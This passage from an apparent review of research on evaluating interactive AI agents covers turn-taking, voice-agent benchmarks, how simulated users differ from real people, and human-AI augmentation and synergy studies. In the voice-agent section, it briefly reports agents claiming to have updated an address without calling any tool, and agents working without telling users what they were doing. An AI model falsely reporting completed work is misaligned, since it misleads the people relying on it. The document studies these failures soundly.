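H is 1 when the user and the agent lead equally often and 0 when only one of them leads. If the agent leads three times out of four, H is about 0.81. H averaged 0.88 for travel plans and 0.63 for related-work sections. A higher value isn't always better, because a user who knows exactly what they want may prefer an agent that follows.

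Communication problems appeared in 65% of the sessions with people, such as when the agent worked without telling the user what it was doing. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by ignoring earlier feedback. These results are from 2024 models, and later training has helped. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) used the simulated version to compare two training methods, and the better one raised the share of finished tasks by 5.5 percentage points for a small model and 2.2 for a larger one.

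In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 64,888 shared workspaces, mainly as training material. The agent and a simulated user take turns. The agent works for a while, then the user looks at the files and may comment, revise a draft or replace some of the source data. If the user replaces a table the agent has already analysed, the agent has to notice the change, reread the table and update everything that depends on it.

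Cowork-Gym compares kinds of training, but it doesn't compare joint work with an agent working alone. On ClawMark, a test in which the task changes over several turns, a model with 27 billion parameters scored 62.3 before training. It scored 69.3 after training on examples with a single user message, and 72.5 when Zou and colleagues added examples with several user messages. Most of the gain thus came from learning to do the work, and less than a third came from practice with a user who comes back with changes.

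### Taking turns

τ²-bench and Cowork-Gym let only one party act at a time, as most interactive evaluations do. This makes runs easier to record and compare, but, as in SWE-Together, a user can't stop an agent halfway through a mistake. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of the rule by having professional travel planners and data analysts use their system both with and without strict turns. The agent was the same in both versions.

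In each profession, 14 of the 20 participants preferred the version without turns. Either result alone could be due to chance, but together they are fairly convincing. Satisfaction among the travel planners rose from 3.55 to 3.95 out of 5, while the quality of the work barely changed. The version with turns locked the user's controls while the agent worked, which may itself have annoyed participants.

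### When both can speak at once

In spoken conversation, people interrupt, say "mm-hmm" and talk to someone else in the room. A voice agent that can listen while it speaks is called full-duplex. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 278 shop, airline and phone tasks, with the same tools and rules as in the text version. The agent and a simulated caller exchange sound in slices of a fifth of a second, and both can speak in the same slice. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt.

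In text, GPT-5 completed 85% of all the tasks and 90% of the phone tasks. The voice agents, released between December 2025 and February 2026, did much worse:

| Voice agent | All tasks, clean | All tasks, realistic | Phone tasks, clean | Phone tasks, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 28% | 21% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 58% | 40% |

In the clean condition, callers have American accents, there is no background noise and nobody interrupts. The realistic condition adds noise, other accents, interruptions, coughs and remarks to other people. Scores were already low in the clean condition, so overlapping speech can't explain most of the gap between voice and text scores. Much of the gap may reflect weaker reasoning, since GPT-4.1, which answers without an extended reasoning stage, scored 54% in text, close to the best voice agent's 51%.

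Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties one at a time to the shop tasks. Interruptions and the other turn-taking behaviour lowered Google's score by 11 points and OpenAI's by 14, but raised xAI's by four. Accents hurt xAI most, lowering its score by 18 points. The agents had different conversational faults. OpenAI's agent responded reliably but reacted to almost every cough and aside, while Google's ignored about half of these but failed to answer nearly a third of the caller's turns.

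Many failures began when the agent misheard a name or email address, even after the caller had spelled it out, and so couldn't verify the account. In a text conversation, the agent would have read it. Other failures had little to do with mishearing, such as when an agent said it had updated an address without calling any tool.

Voice agents have improved quickly. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, helped by a voice model from xAI that reasons before it acts. By late October, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 had scored 84.7% on the English tasks on Sierra's leaderboard, about the same as the best text agents in the spring.

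Phonic 1 leads Artificial Analysis' speech-to-speech leaderboard with 79.9%, and GPT-Live-1 scores 74.5% with GPT-6 Astra doing the reasoning. These scores aren't interchangeable with Sierra's. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave only 52.1% to xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, the model that scored 67% in Sierra's test. The gap between voice and text has clearly narrowed, but its current size depends on who runs the test.

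An agent that can complete a fixed set of requests may also struggle when the user changes them partway through. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a simulated user speak while tools were still running or while the agent was reading out results. The user first made five requests, which took between 5 and 60 seconds each. When the user changed nothing after that, the five voice agents reported every result in 80% of cases on average. This fell to 68% when the user asked to hear one result first, 74% when the user withdrew a request and 59% when the user added one.

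An extra request gives the agent one more thing to forget, so some decline is expected. If the agents were equally likely to report each result, independently of the others, a rate of 80% for reporting all five would imply about 77% for all six. The actual rate was 59%, which suggests that the change itself disrupted the work. Each agent faced only 20 cases of each kind, so these averages are more reliable than the differences between agents.

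Interruptions during the report caused a problem that text agents don't face. A voice agent may have generated a whole answer when the user has heard only half of it. If the agent treats the whole answer as delivered, it skips the part the user didn't hear. After the user asked for a pause, GPT-Live-1 always resumed and left nothing out, while Gemini 3.8 Live resumed in 90% of cases but omitted 43% of the items. On average, the agents resumed in 74% of cases after a pause but in only 49% after a question, even though they answered every question and had instructions to finish the report.

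The callers in all these voice tests are programs, and Ray and colleagues note that their simulated caller is more patient than a real person. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, people carry out the same task, such as booking a dental appointment, with two unidentified voice agents and choose the one they prefer. The top-rated agent, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed 74.6% of its tasks. GPT-Realtime-2.1 at its high setting completed 91.5%, but its lower rating implies that people would choose the Gemini agent over it about 71% of the time.

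## Simulated users and how far they resemble people

The Speech Agent Arena uses people, but few other evaluations do, mainly because people are expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 workers $20 an hour to get help from nine language models with maths problems or with documents such as emails and blog posts. The 909 conversations took more than 20 minutes each and together cost about $10,000. Simulated conversations cost less than 3% as much.

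People also vary a lot. In 34 cases, two workers took the same maths problem to the same model, and in 12 of them only one worker reached the right answer. A simulator starts from the same instructions for every agent, so a difference between two agents is less likely to come from a difference between their testers. Researchers can also repeat the test later, as long as the model that plays the user is still available.

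### Four kinds of simulator

The simplest simulators follow a script or look up stored answers, as in ClarEval and HiL-Bench. In AppWorld-UL, a language model puts the stored answers into words, and even in this limited role, the choice of model affects scores. When Chen and colleagues changed the model that played the user, GPT-5.5's score as the agent ranged from 39.2% with GPT-4.1 to 44.5% with GPT-5. This 5.3-point range, which they consider small, is most of the 6.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the best agent in their main results.

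τ-bench and most tests like it instead prompt a general-purpose model to play the customer and let it choose its own words. Developers have trained these models to be helpful assistants, and the training shows. Dou and colleagues found that their simulated students wrote long, polite messages that set out all their reasoning, while real students wrote much less.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models on the human side of conversations instead. They took about 384,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had a language model summarise what each person wanted, leaving out the details. They then trained a small model, UserLM-8b, to write the person's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when the person would stop. Assistants prompted to play the user tend to keep chatting past that point. UserLM-8b's opening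 messages were about as varied as real people's, while GPT-4o's were much less so. Among the models they tried, those that were better assistants were worse at simulating users.

GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths problems when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues take the lower figure as more realistic. The score could also be lower because a small model sometimes explains the problem badly. Only a trial with people on the same problems could distinguish between these explanations.

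Other researchers build a simulator from the record of one real user. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o read a real conversation and write a profile of the person, covering what they knew about each concept in the problem, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. GPT-4o then played that person with other assistants, and a language model rated the assistants. Using these profiles raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and real users' ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents, where 1 means the same order. SWE-Together's simulator also works from a real user's record.

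A profile can also contain details that didn't come from the user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asked for accurate speech software that would run on an ordinary processor. The agent chose two programs, and the profile then listed both as requirements. A simulated user with that profile could complain when a new agent picked something better, even though the real person would never have complained.

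### People and simulators on the same tasks

The Sim2Real study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues is the most direct comparison of simulated users with people. Its name comes from robotics, where a robot trained in simulation may fail in the real world. The researchers tested one agent, built on GPT-5.2, on τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks and varied only the customer, with 451 people and 31 language models playing the role.

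Each person read a customer's instructions in a side panel, chatted with the agent as that customer, and filled in a survey afterwards. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations. An automatic check removed conversations in which the participant hadn't played the role properly. The least careful participants are therefore missing, which may make people look slightly easier to serve than they are.

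The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, and less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate people, including UserLM-8b. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to these models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. Some of the models took the wrong role and opened the conversation by introducing themselves as customer service.

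To find out why the agent did better with most simulators, the researchers compared four kinds of behaviour:

- **Communication style.** This covers features such as length, politeness and punctuation. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, and GPT-4o did so in 1%. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, people in 15%.
- **Information pattern.** This is how much the customer reveals and how early. Asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, on the same task, gave both in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.
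- **Clarification.** This covers questions, doubt and certainty. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. UserLM-8b hardly ever did.
- **Reaction to errors.** This covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan. When the agent opened the wrong booking, a person repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and agreed to add three bags to a booking that it hadn't confirmed was the right one.

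Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in "easy mode". A simulated customer who volunteers every detail and forgives every mistake doesn't test whether the agent can cope without that help.

The figures for reactions to errors are the least certain because the program searched every customer message for words suggesting annoyance or a change of plan, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. For example, a customer who writes "instead" while choosing between two lamps counts as changing plan.

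### The likeness index

The researchers turned each comparison into a score from 0 to 100. If a behaviour has the value M for a simulator and H for people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The score for short messages is about 7. Averaging the scores within each kind of behaviour gives four numbers.

A fifth number measures whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks with a simulator as with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, using the agent's average success across all the simulators. They then calculate

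calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |success with simulator − success with people|.

An invented example with three groups shows how this works:

| Difficulty | Share of tasks | Success with simulator | Success with people | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.04 |
| Medium | 50% | 70% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Easy | 30% | 95% | 85% | 0.03 |

The calibration error is 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.17. Overall, the agent succeeds 65.5% of the time with the simulator and 56.5% with people, a difference of nine points. The calibration error is larger because the simulator makes hard tasks look too hard and the others too easy, and these errors don't cancel out in the formula.

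The sixth number compares the simulator's survey answers with people's. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six, with the calibration error subtracted from 1 and multiplied by 100. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three human groups with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The table also includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored much lower:

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
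|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Task success (from calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

Communication style accounts for about 42% of DeepSeek's shortfall. Some of its features, such as how often a customer types a dash, probably make little difference to an agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote much less like a person, but its calibration error was no larger than the error between two groups of people. A researcher who only wanted to know how often an agent succeeds might do better with Claude, despite its low index.

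More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Better instructions didn't fix this either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after mistakes. It became less polite, as people are, but it expressed too much doubt and used even more dashes. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

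### When the customer and the program disagree

The survey also asked people whether the agent had completed their task. They said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic scoring marked as failures, and they rated 33% of those marked as passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. People were therefore about as likely to report success when τ-bench recorded a failure as when it recorded a pass. If the 63.6% success rate holds for all 495 conversations, people's judgments differed from τ-bench's scores in nearly half of them.

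Customers are sometimes wrong about how well an agent did. They can't see the database, so they may be satisfied when an agent promises a refund but never issues it. They may also be pleased when an agent breaks a company rule in their favour, or unhappy when it correctly refuses a request. The survey had a separate answer for tasks that failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of conversations with that answer had passed the automatic check. Some of the 33% may be refusals of this kind.

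The program can also be wrong, because some of τ-bench's answer keys are faulty and the program accepts only the ending its designers foresaw. A participant playing a role may overlook a line in the instructions, get everything they asked for and report success, while the program fails the run over the missing request. A real customer is less likely to forget something they want.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) also found little connection between satisfaction and success. Three people rated 150 conversations from τ²-bench, and the correlation between their satisfaction and verified success was −0.147, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship in a sample of that size. The raters largely agreed with one another, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

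Neither measure can replace the other. A company needs to know whether its agent changed the right records, which only someone who can see the records and knows the policy can judge. It also needs to know whether customers would come back, which an automatic check of the database can't measure. A reviewer with the policy, the database and the conversation could decide which side was right in the disputed cases.

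A simulated customer's opinion is a poor substitute for a real one. When GPT-5.1 answered the same survey as people, it rated the agent's resemblance to a human representative 1.11 points higher than they did, on a scale with only three steps. It also reported more willingness to use the agent again, although it rated task completion slightly lower.

### Which people the simulator resembles

People differ from one another as well as from simulators. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each participant worked through four of 18 τ-bench shop tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o.

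The researchers compared simulators with one another on all 115 shop tasks before comparing them with people. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the simulator between two tests could therefore mistake a difference of up to nine points for an improvement in the agent.

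To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose the 18 tasks so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer averaged 50%. With American participants, it was 45.2%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

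The calibration error, here in percentage points, was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. In the other countries, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34, so the fairest comparison is within that age group:

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
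| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulator was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants. Some inaccuracy is unavoidable, because one simulator produces one set of success rates and can't match every group when their results differ. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance.

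The calibration errors are probably somewhat too high for every group. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs, then compared people with the same results. A task that the agent can do 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing all five runs and being counted as having a 0% success rate. People would be bound to do better than that. The Sim2Real study reduces this problem by sorting tasks by their average over many simulators.

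Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than conversations with simulators. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible. With people, the customer alone was at fault in 62% of cases and the agent alone in about 24%. With simulators, the customer was at fault in 40% and the agent in 49%. A team that studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's mistakes and might never see how the agent handles a customer who misunderstands.

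Changing the simulator's instructions reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling it to be less polite reduced the error for Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a typical name and a home city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points and increased it for Kenyans by 8.6.

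### Ten deliberate faults

Anyone who relies on these measures assumes that a better score means a better simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this assumption in November 2026 by adding faults to simulators. They took recorded sessions in which people had worked with agents on things such as web apps, games and designs. For each session, they built a simulator from the user's profile and ran it with an agent, then added a fault to the simulator and ran it again with the same agent. A useful measure should give the faulty version a lower score.

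They tried ten faults on four existing sets of measures. One set came from SimulatorArena, one from SWE-Together, one from the Sim2Real study and one from *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for building simulated users. A set caught a fault if at least one of its measures fell by more than chance would explain. The set adapted from the Sim2Real study caught none. The others did better:

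| What the faulty simulator does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent and excuses its errors | missed | missed | missed |
| Stays dissatisfied because the original agent was bad | caught | caught | caught |
| Approves broken work | caught | missed | missed |
| Stops too early | missed | missed | caught |
| States all its requirements at the start | caught | caught | caught |
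| Pursues a different goal | missed | caught | missed |
| Forgets the user's firm requirements | missed | missed | caught |
| Writes in a different style | caught | missed | caught |
| Diagnoses bugs and suggests fixes | caught | caught | caught |
| Switches language | caught | caught | missed |

Together, these three sets caught nine of the ten faults, so researchers who used all three would miss little except favouritism. But favouritism is the fault most likely to rank the wrong agent first. The table also overstates how well broken work was caught. SimulatorArena's measures detected a change in the simulator's writing style, but their rating of the agent rose by about one point out of ten.

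Simulators approve incomplete work even when nobody has tampered with them. In one session, the user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the two images, while another delivered only text that the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both "perfect".

Reading the conversations is not a reliable way to catch faults either. When people saw a sound and a faulty conversation side by side, they picked out the faulty one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This casts some doubt on evaluations that ask people how human a simulated user seems, such as VISTA's.

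Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also designed a new set of measures, which detected all ten faults. That result is less impressive because the same team chose the faults. The measures are also poor at telling individual faulty conversations from sound ones. With a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the faulty conversations, the most effective measure also rejected 90% of the sound ones.

The new set works on three levels. It checks whether a simulator puts agents in the same order as real users do, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps to the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents. The researchers scored six simulators from 0 to 100 on 351 real sessions:

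| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, played by Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile, played by GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile, played by GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a specially trained model | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator led on all three levels. The simulator from SimulatorArena ranked the agents most accurately but was not the most lifelike on either of the other two levels. It put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did, compared with 26 for the profile played by Sonnet 5. The four-pair difference is small, but the result fits the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Sim2Real study. How closely a simulator resembles people is partly separate from how accurately it evaluates agents.

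### What the ten faults mean for the likeness index

A high User-Sim Index is weak evidence that a simulator is fit for evaluating agents. The index compares averages over many conversations, so a simulator can score well even if individual simulated users pursue the wrong goal or accept bad work. The gap between 76.0 and 92.7 also doesn't measure how much simulation distorts an agent's score.

The index may still be useful, although it caught none of the ten faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested only its behavioural part, without the calibration error or the survey, so it had one measure for catching each fault while the other sets had several. The index fell in 91% of the samples when the simulator changed its writing style and in 86% when the simulator helped with debugging, but the test required about 97.5%. The original index also looks for English words, and some of the sessions were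 in other languages.

The test doesn't affect the Sim2Real study's main result. The agent's success rates, 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, come from the same automatic check on the same tasks and don't depend on the index.

### Simulation followed by a human check

Simulators can still be useful for comparing agents, even if they inflate every agent's score. If a simulator adds ten points to every score, the agents stay in the same order. The order becomes unreliable when a simulator favours some agents over others. For example, an agent that rarely asks questions gains most from a simulated user who volunteers everything. Using several simulators can expose some of these effects, but not a trait they all share, such as excessive politeness.

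The case for simulators is strongest when they are used for a narrow purpose. Chen and colleagues' simulated user, which only gives prepared answers, can show, for example, whether an agent asks for a missing address, but not whether a customer would put up with the question.

For wider claims, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set. The smaller set should cover each type of work and include easy and hard tasks. Researchers should then report whether the ranking and main conclusions hold with human users. They should also keep the human conversations used to improve a simulator separate from those used to test it.

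The closer two agents are in performance, the more conversations a human check needs to tell them apart. Suppose two agents' true success rates with people are 70% and 50%. By a standard calculation, about 90 conversations per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 70% and 60%, it takes about 350 per agent. At the roughly $11 per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, the first check would cost about $2,000 and the second almost $8,000. Giving both agents the same tasks would reduce the number of conversations somewhat, but agents only two or three points apart would still need thousands.

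## Comparing people with AI, people alone and AI alone

A test with real users shows how well people do with an AI system, but not whether the people or the system would have done as well alone. To find out, researchers run the same tasks under three conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

A person and an AI working as a pair show augmentation if they do better than the person alone, and synergy if they do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose the person scores 60 alone, the AI scores 90 alone and the pair scores 75. The pair shows augmentation because it scores 15 points more than the person, but not synergy because it scores 15 points less than the AI. If the AI had scored 50 alone, the pair would show both, because its score would be 15 points above the better of the two individual scores, the person's 60.

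A patient deciding whether to consult a chatbot needs to know about augmentation. Synergy matters when a hospital is deciding whether a doctor should review a program's X-ray readings, because the hospital could also let the program work alone. Experiments on how much AI speeds people up use time as the score, but most of the studies below measure accuracy or quality.

### A trial of medical advice

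An Oxford-led team, Bean, Payne and colleagues, ran a large randomized trial of medical advice for the public, released in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers wrote ten detailed medical scenarios, and 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom had to work out what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever source they normally would, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

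*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a trial in which the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, more than 60 percentage points lower. They also did no better than the control group, so the trial found no augmentation.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect details. For example, someone might mention a headache but not that it came on suddenly, which is the detail that would most worry a doctor. The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information, which a person without medical training may be unable to tell from sound advice. Neither existing benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

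The models' solo score of 94.9% came from written scenarios in which someone had already selected and ordered the relevant facts. A doctor normally does this by taking the patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The models had the benefit of this step without doing it, so their score is best read as the result for a patient whose history someone has already taken.

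The three models, which included GPT-4o, date from 2024. It is still uncertain whether newer models have narrowed the gap, because later health studies mostly address other questions. *SymptomAI* (2026) comes closest to testing the weakness that the Oxford team found. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom assessment, to test whether a model instructed to ask follow-up questions produces a better list of possible conditions than one that lets the user lead. It compares the models' lists with clinicians' own. All five versions use a language model, so the study can't show whether people would have done as well without one.

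Other recent tests leave out the user. In one, ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended too little urgency in more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how general this result is. Of the 33 errors, 28 came from one pair of asthma cases, and a clinician who checked those cases didn't agree that they were emergencies. When six models received the original study's reference prompts, they made this kind of error 17% of the time, always on asthma. The dispute is about how a model judges a prepared description, and better judgment wouldn't help a patient who leaves out the decisive symptom.

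Surveys can't fill the gap either. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care. Most of the evidence in those studies was about what people thought of chatbots or intended to do, not what they did.

### Exam questions answered through a conversation

Users in the medical trial had to describe a situation. In a simpler test, users receive a question that they could copy word for word. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran all three conditions on 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models.

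The main study had 650 paid workers, who earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. Half the workers, chosen at random, had to try each of the nine questions themselves before turning to the chatbot, while the others went straight to it.

The models' solo scores were a poor guide to how well people did with them. Leaderboards often require a model to reply with only the letter of its answer. This letter-only score differed from the score of person-model pairs by an average of 21 percentage points across the ten combinations of subject and model. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely, the average difference was ten points. On individual questions, the correlation between a model's free answers and the pairs' answers was about 0.45. It would have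 been at least 0.88 if both had measured the same thing.

Knowing how accurate people were alone didn't help much to predict how accurate they would be with the model. A formula that combined the person's and the model's solo accuracy correlated with the pairs' accuracy at 0.55 in one group of workers and 0.63 in the other. Researchers who have tested people and AI separately therefore still have to test them together.

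The choice of model also mattered less when people used the chatbot. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models were tested alone, but by nine points among workers who went straight to the chatbot and five among those who answered the question themselves first.

In mathematics, people working with GPT-4o scored higher than people alone but lower than GPT-4o alone. One reason is that users entered a near-copy of the benchmark question, received an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations.

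Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always solved alone. In 36% of them, the model gave the correct answer but the user submitted a different one. In the other 64%, the model gave either no clear answer (43%) or a wrong one (21%). In 69% of all the conversations examined, the user had not begun with a near-copy of the question, and a common mistake was asking a related question that left out something essential.

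Users working with a model also correctly answered some questions that the model nearly always got wrong alone. In a little under half of these conversations, the model gave the correct answer, apparently helped by the way the user asked. In the rest, the user chose the right answer even though the model never gave it.

Workers who answered before using the chatbot went on to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If half of the first answers were right, accuracy would rise by 22 percentage points, with 27 gained from corrections and five lost to new errors. Some of these answers might have changed on a second look without the chatbot, but no group of workers reconsidered their answers alone.

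### What hundreds of experiments show together

ChatBench found augmentation and the medical trial didn't, so the result of a single experiment depends heavily on its task. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) did this for more than 100 studies, most of which predate generative AI. Its October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new.

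The experiments use different scales, so the authors convert each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores typically vary within a group, with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 20 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of ten points.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
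|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Range for the second comparison (95% confidence) | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

On average, AI helps people, but the pair does worse than the better partner alone. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the newer figures would mean the pair scored about 11 points higher than the person alone and seven points lower than the better of the two. The ranges overlap widely, so the table doesn't show that synergy has become rarer, but it contains no evidence that generative AI has made synergy the norm.

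Results varied widely around the averages. In the 2024 data, pairs gained when the person was better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. In the newer data, people improved most when the AI was stronger than they were. These findings are compatible, because a strong AI can raise a person's score a lot and still score higher alone. Both augmentation and synergy were greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. These patterns are presented as ideas for new experiments, because studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

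The evidence has several weaknesses. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* include a score for the AI alone, so more than 90% of them can't be used to test for synergy. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, which has to beat the higher of the person's and the AI's solo scores. When those two scores are close, the higher one is more likely to be an overestimate.

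### Skill alone and skill with AI

Averages also combine people who use AI well with people who don't. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) fits a statistical model to answers from 667 ChatBench participants. The model estimates the difficulty of each question and two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. It predicted held-out answers better than a model with a single ability per person.

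People's ability alone and their ability with AI were related but clearly different. The correlation was 0.34, or 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone instead of three, which allows a more precise estimate of solo ability. People who did best alone were therefore likely, but not certain, to do best with AI. People with low solo ability gained the most, and the variance in ability was 59% smaller with AI than without it.

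To find out what good users do differently, Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate each person's messages for signs of thinking about what the AI knew and needed to know. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not detectably better alone. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.22) with the part of a person's skill with AI that solo skill didn't predict. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a well-specified message could earn both a high rating and a good reply without any such thinking.

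Whether a gain counts as synergy depends on the baseline. Riedl and Weidmann report that people gained 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, and call these gains synergy. The gains are measured against the person alone, so this report calls them augmentation. Riedl and Weidmann also find that pairs beat GPT-4o alone, which they say answered 71% of the questions correctly. Chang and colleagues, using largely the same data, found that pairs did worse than GPT-4o on 57% of questions and better on only 15%.

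This is probably because the two teams scored the AI alone in different ways. Riedl and Weidmann found a 32-point gap between the two models working alone, while Chang and colleagues found a 25-point gap when the models could answer freely. A model that must reply with one letter can't work through a calculation first, so a person working with the AI can beat it more easily. A fair test of synergy lets the AI reason as fully alone as it does with a user.

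Some of Riedl and Weidmann's evidence is closer to synergy in the strict sense. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably have got wrong, pairs did 4.6 points better than the more accurate of the two (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). Pairs couldn't have made that gain just by picking the better partner's answer.

They also applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people worked either alone or with written advice from an AI that they couldn't reply to. On every question where the AI was wrong, people with the advice did worse than people alone. Conversation may have given the ChatBench users a chance to catch errors that the readers of fixed advice missed. However, the two experiments also used different AI systems and tasks, so conversation may not fully explain the difference.

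### Centaur evaluations

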